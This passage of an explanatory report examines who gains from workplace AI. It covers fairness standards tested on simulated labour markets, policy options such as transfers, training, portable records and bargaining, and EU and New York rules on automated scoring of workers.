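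Workers can still be better off. If the occupation's revenue grows from $100 million to $140 million, workers get $112 million and the owners of the AI get $28 million. Pay rises by 12 per cent, but 70 per cent of the extra revenue goes to the owners. The model doesn't include what happens to that money afterwards, and Althoff and Reichardt acknowledge that owners of capital may gain disproportionately. Since high earners tend to own more shares, the gap in total income could widen even if the 90–10 wage ratio fell.

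There is less evidence on profits. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Eisfeldt and colleagues (2023) arguing that generative AI has raised firms' profitability by reducing labour costs. Higher profitability is consistent with employers keeping part of the gain, but it doesn't show how large that part is or whether competitors will later force firms to pass it on to customers.

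Hampole and colleagues' data run from 2010 to 2023, so they mostly cover older kinds of AI. Firms that used AI more heavily grew faster in sales, profits and employment. Within those firms, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell relative to other occupations, but the firms' growth created enough jobs to offset most of the loss. Owners and workers can therefore both gain when cheaper production brings in new customers. Food-preparation workers' share of total employment fell because their employers seldom used AI and grew more slowly, even though AI did almost none of these workers' tasks.

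An earlier abstract of the Danish study, which Slashdot (2025) quotes, reported an average time saving of 3 per cent and a weak effect on wages. If workers had received the full value of that time, their earnings should have risen by about 3 per cent, which is more than the later results allow. Some of the benefit must have gone to employers or customers, or to workers as an easier day, which wouldn't appear in their pay.

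## What fair and inclusive gains would require

People who call the gains from AI "fair" or "inclusive" may be using any of five standards. The table defines each standard and applies it to Zhang's simulated labour platform, where employers use AI to judge workers' ability and effort.

| Standard | What it asks | Simulated competition | Simulated monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No losers | No skill group ends up worse off | Met | Not met |
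| Worst-off first | The least skilled gain more than anyone else | Not met, as they gain least | Not met, as medium-ability workers gain most |
| Proportional gains | Every group gains the same percentage | Unknown without welfare before AI | Not met |
| Equal access | Everyone can get the same tools and training | Not simulated | Not simulated |
| Equal accuracy | Employers' AI judges every group equally well | Assumed | Assumed |

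Competition passes the no-losers test because every group gains, but it fails the worst-off-first test because low-ability workers gain only 0.22 units of welfare while high-ability workers gain 1.86. On the paper's figures, monopoly fails the no-losers test because high-ability workers lose 0.55 units, and it also fails the worst-off-first test. But if medium-ability workers also lose, as Zhang writes, monopoly passes the worst-off-first test, because low-ability workers are then the only group that doesn't lose. Their gain is just 0.02 units, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Few people would want to rely on a standard that a market can meet mainly by making other groups worse off.

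The philosopher John Rawls proposed a test that avoids the problem. Under this test, the best arrangement is the one that leaves the worst-off as well off as possible, even if other people gain more. Judged by AI's effect alone, that arrangement is competition, because the effect on the worst-off is 0.22 with competition and 0.02 without it.

Some workers can also lose even when their group gains on average. The same paper includes a simpler simulation with one employer and one period. In it, low-ability workers' share of those selected fell by 2.2 percentage points when the employer had AI, while medium-ability workers' share rose by 3 points. If the welfare figures for the competitive market cover only people who get work, some low-ability workers may have lost out in that market too.

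Assessing all workers equally accurately can conflict with giving priority to the worst-off. For example, if AI interviews let employers judge junior candidates almost as accurately as senior ones, weak juniors can no longer pass for average.

### Why competition isn't enough

When employers compete for workers, people can earn more if AI makes them more productive or reveals that they are more productive than employers thought. But AI doesn't raise everyone's productivity equally, and no employer profits from paying people extra just because they started with little.

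Competition among sellers also pushes prices down, which passes part of the gain to customers, including low-paid workers. If AI lowered all prices by 2 per cent, a household that spends $20,000 a year would save $400 and one that spends $100,000 would save $2,000. The gains would be proportional to spending but far from equal. In practice, a household's savings depend on how much it buys of the things AI makes cheaper. A poor household might benefit a great deal from cheaper legal advice but only indirectly from cheaper corporate software.

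Competition for workers also doesn't stop AI suppliers from taking much of the gain. Leigh points out that factories bought their own electrical machinery, whereas many businesses now get AI as a service from a few outside companies, which could come to operate like toll roads. He also cites a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth. Most of that return goes to households that already own more capital, and it compounds.

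### Share the gains afterwards or shape them beforehand?

One approach is to let companies use AI wherever it is most productive and then share the gains through taxes and public spending. This leaves more to share because it doesn't hold back useful tools, and governments don't have to predict which workers each tool will help.

The simulated competitive market gives a rough idea of how much redistribution fair gains might require. The average worker there gains 0.80 units. To give every worker that amount, a government would have to take about 57 per cent of high-ability workers' gain and pass most of it to low-ability workers. This assumes that the tax doesn't discourage anyone from working and that the government knows how much of each person's income is due to AI. In the simulated monopoly, workers lose on average, so no transfer among them could leave every group better off, and the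 money would have to come from the employer.

The best objection is that the gains may never be shared. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that when many American factory workers lost their jobs to competition from Chinese imports, public transfers replaced only a small part of the income lost in the affected areas. With AI, the winners and losers may live in different countries. Leigh warns that cheap AI expertise threatens economies such as India and the Philippines, which sell services abroad. An American tax on AI profits would not help a Filipino support agent unless American voters agreed to send the money overseas.

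The alternative is to influence which tools developers build and how employers use them, so that pay is fairer before any tax. This can do things a transfer can't, such as give a trainee practice or correct an assessment that wrongly rates somebody as unskilled. A tool's design can matter a lot. In the high-school maths experiment, a tutor that gave hints largely avoided the harm done by one that gave answers. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies underinvest in technology that creates new expert work, which would justify public support for it.

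To support particular tools, a government has to know in advance which ones deserve it. A tool that lets paralegals do part of a lawyer's job may help paralegals and hurt young lawyers, and a later version may do that work without either of them. A government that funded the tool would then have helped one group at the expense of another, perhaps for only a few years. Transfers require less foresight because governments can make them after losses have happened. So there is a good case for using transfers to replace lost income, and for reserving rules about tools and jobs for harms that money can't easily repair, such as missed training.

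### Access, training and checked tools

Most of the specific proposals haven't had a proper test on workers.

| Proposal | Closest evidence on generative AI | Tested on workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI tools | Experiments and company rollouts | Yes |
| Training in using AI | A short introduction for consultants; study plans for students | Barely |
| Tools that carry checked expertise | An assistant trained on top agents' chats; checked study materials | Partly |
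| Portable work records | Theory | No |
| Pay for experts whose work trains AI | Argument | No |
| Bargaining over the gains | Argument | No |
| Taxes and transfers | Long experience, but not with gains from AI | Not for AI |
| Competition policy | A simulation of separate markets | No |

Access is the requirement with the most evidence behind it, but equal access wouldn't produce equal gains. The Kenyan owners with struggling businesses did worse with an AI mentor. Access also helps little in jobs where AI can't do much, so buying licences for every janitor and fast-food worker might narrow the gap in use without raising their pay much.

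Training is meant to help people use their access well. Anand and Idan recommend that companies give staff short courses in writing prompts and checking answers, but their experiment with students didn't test such a course. Apart from the map of topics, which made novices' results less spread out, it tested only an extra hour of study a day and permission to study together. The groups given these must each have been small.

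The little evidence from workers is discouraging. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of the Boston consultants a brief introduction to using GPT-4. On the case that GPT-4 handled badly, about 60 per cent of these consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70 per cent of those who had GPT-4 without the introduction and 84 per cent of those without AI. The introduction didn't protect them from GPT-4's mistakes, and it may have made them trust the tool more. A longer course focused on those mistakes might have worked better.

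The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally required companies that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July so that companies only have to take measures to help their staff learn about AI. According to its preamble, the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

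Workers may need less training if someone else has already checked the AI's output. On the British economics course that Dang and Nguyen studied, the teaching assistant compared the AI's definitions, examples and quiz answers with the course material, and regenerated anything vague or inconsistent with it. Students then received the material labelled as AI-generated and verified. In conversations with 36 students, the label seemed to give them a reason to use the material without stopping them from questioning it.

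The closest workplace equivalent is the customer-support assistant that learned from top agents, although nobody checked its suggestions before agents saw them. Dang and Nguyen also cite research by Liao and colleagues (2024) in which inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. Dang and Nguyen argue that AI narrows gaps when it carries expertise that weaker users lack, or when its answers are reliable enough to need little checking. That fits most of the evidence, but nobody has randomly given some workers checked advice and others the same advice unchecked.

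Checking also takes skilled labour. If checking a set of materials takes 40 hours at $50 an hour, it costs $2,000, which is about $24 per user with 85 users but $400 with five. Large employers, trade associations and colleges can afford this more easily than small firms. Checking also makes more sense for knowledge that changes slowly, such as basic accounting, than for advice that is out of date within a month.

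### Work records and pay for experts

Workers gain little from being good at their jobs if only their current employer knows. If they could show rival employers the current employer's AI assessment of them, those employers would have a reason to offer higher pay.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, creates a right of this kind for people who find work through digital platforms. They can take the data that a platform's automated systems hold about their work, including ratings and reviews, to another platform or employer. The platform must provide free tools for this and, if the worker asks, send the data directly.

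Portable records should help skilled workers, but they could hurt the least skilled even if showing them is voluntary. Suppose three translators produce $30, $20 and $10 an hour, and employers pay each of them $20 because they can't tell them apart. If the best translator shows a record, employers will expect the other two to produce $15 on average, so the second will show a record too. Employers can then infer that the third produces $10. The best translator's pay rises to $30, and the weakest one's falls to $10. Records also don't help newcomers, who don't have one yet, and a five-star rating for short translations may mean little to a client who needs a book translated.

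Another proposal is to pay experts when AI learns from their work. The customer-support assistant, for example, learned from the best agents' chats and raised average output by about 0.3 issues an hour. If the company paid a tenth of the value of that gain to the top fifth of agents, each would receive the value of 0.15 issues an hour, or 7.5 per cent of an average agent's previous output. This would give good agents a reason to keep writing replies worth copying, and some compensation for their skills becoming less scarce.

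It is hard to decide whose work mattered. Agents might write longer chats or avoid awkward customers if they thought this would raise their share of the payments. Tracing each contribution would be far harder with a general chatbot trained on text by millions of people. The payments would also go to people who are already good at their jobs, so the proposal is a way to treat contributors fairly rather than to put the worst-off first.

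### Bargaining, taxes and competition policy

Collective bargaining matters most where workers have few other employers to choose from. If only one publisher hires translators and it uses AI to find out how little a fast translator would accept, the translators can still insist on a share of the publisher's savings by negotiating together. Where many employers compete, there is less to bargain over, and some people will lose their jobs if workers demand more than the work is worth. Unions also tend to represent people who already have jobs. If they win protection for existing staff, employers may hire even fewer beginners.

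Algorithms can make organising riskier. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised its riders through a system that reduced their access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The European Union's directive requires platforms to give workers a private channel to talk to each other and their representatives. Platforms must also consult those representatives before introducing automated management or changing it substantially. Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to advise the representatives, provided that the cost is proportionate.

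Taxes and transfers can support people whom neither training nor a union will help, but the choice of tax matters. Higher taxes on wages would miss any gains from AI that go to owners. Taxes on profits would capture those gains, although companies can move profits abroad. A tax on AI use would be harder to avoid in some businesses, but it would discourage tools that help workers as well as tools that replace them.

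For markets with one dominant employer or platform, Zhang suggests transparency requirements, compulsory data sharing and limits on price discrimination, which here means paying people differently for the same work based on the lowest pay each would accept. For markets with a few large firms, where a firm with much better AI could attract the best workers and force its rivals to spend heavily to keep up, Zhang suggests data portability, support for smaller firms and action against collusion. But Zhang didn't simulate any of these policies. Workers did better in the simulated competitive market, but that doesn't show what would happen if a government broke up a real platform, which is useful to freelancers partly because it has many clients.

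Limits on personalised pay also have a drawback, because the lone publisher might go back to giving slow translators less work so that fast ones have less reason to pose as slow.

### What the law says about scoring and monitoring workers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive contains the most detailed rules. Where the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The rules on automated systems also protect self-employed people who work through platforms:

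- Platforms must tell workers what data their systems use, which factors matter most in automated decisions, and how much weight each one gets. Applicants must get information about the systems used in recruitment before it starts.
- Automated systems may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or try to predict whether they will join a union.
- A human being must make any decision to suspend a worker or close an account. The worker must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.
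- Workers can ask for a review of such decisions, and the platform has two weeks to reply.
- At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including whether they treat people equally.

The right to an explanation and review doesn't cover freelancers who count as business users under another EU regulation. None of the directive applies to people who work for an ordinary employer. The right also doesn't require a system to be equally accurate for everyone. But people who know the main criteria and can challenge a decision are more likely to uncover mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli, of the campaign group Human Rights Watch, cite its survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer,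 so the true rate could be lower.

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which EU governments had to have in place by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on research by the news site EUobserver. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Unions fear some countries will use the occasion to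 weaken their existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026).

Platform workers in most of the EU therefore can't yet rely on the full set of rights, but they already have some protection. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

Spain's experience suggests that passing a law may not be enough. In 2021 the country gave food couriers employment status and set rules for algorithmic transparency. Some companies changed how they employed people, but EUobserver reports that the largest, Glovo, continued to hire riders as self-employed contractors. A platform can also put a subcontractor between itself and the worker. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on such subcontracting in German food delivery, where the upper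 house of parliament has suggested making platforms employ their workers directly. The directive allows subcontracting but requires the same level of protection for subcontracted workers.

The AI Act covers ordinary employers as well. It classes AI as "high-risk" if employers use it to recruit people, decide on promotions or dismissals, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitor performance. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 57*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble, says that such systems can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights. The European Commission's examples include software that screens applicants for apprenticeships. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's note on the Commission's draft guidelines, says that human involvement alone doesn't change how the law classifies a system, so employers can't avoid the rules just by having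 a person look at the results.

However, the main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and several other fields, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The regulation also makes it easier to test for equal accuracy by letting more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Employers can't check whether a tool judges ethnic groups equally well without knowing who belongs to which group.

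Yusifli, a legal researcher, argues that the Act treats workplace AI too much like a product that needs a safety check, and does too little about the unequal power between employers and workers. The simulated monopoly illustrates the point, since even perfectly accurate, unbiased AI could help a dominant employer pay skilled workers less.

New York City took a narrower approach. In July 2023 it began enforcing Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects or highly rates people of different sexes and races. A tool could pass even if its ratings were much less accurate for one group than another, and the audit doesn't compare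 juniors with experienced workers. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits for only 18. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, outsiders couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.
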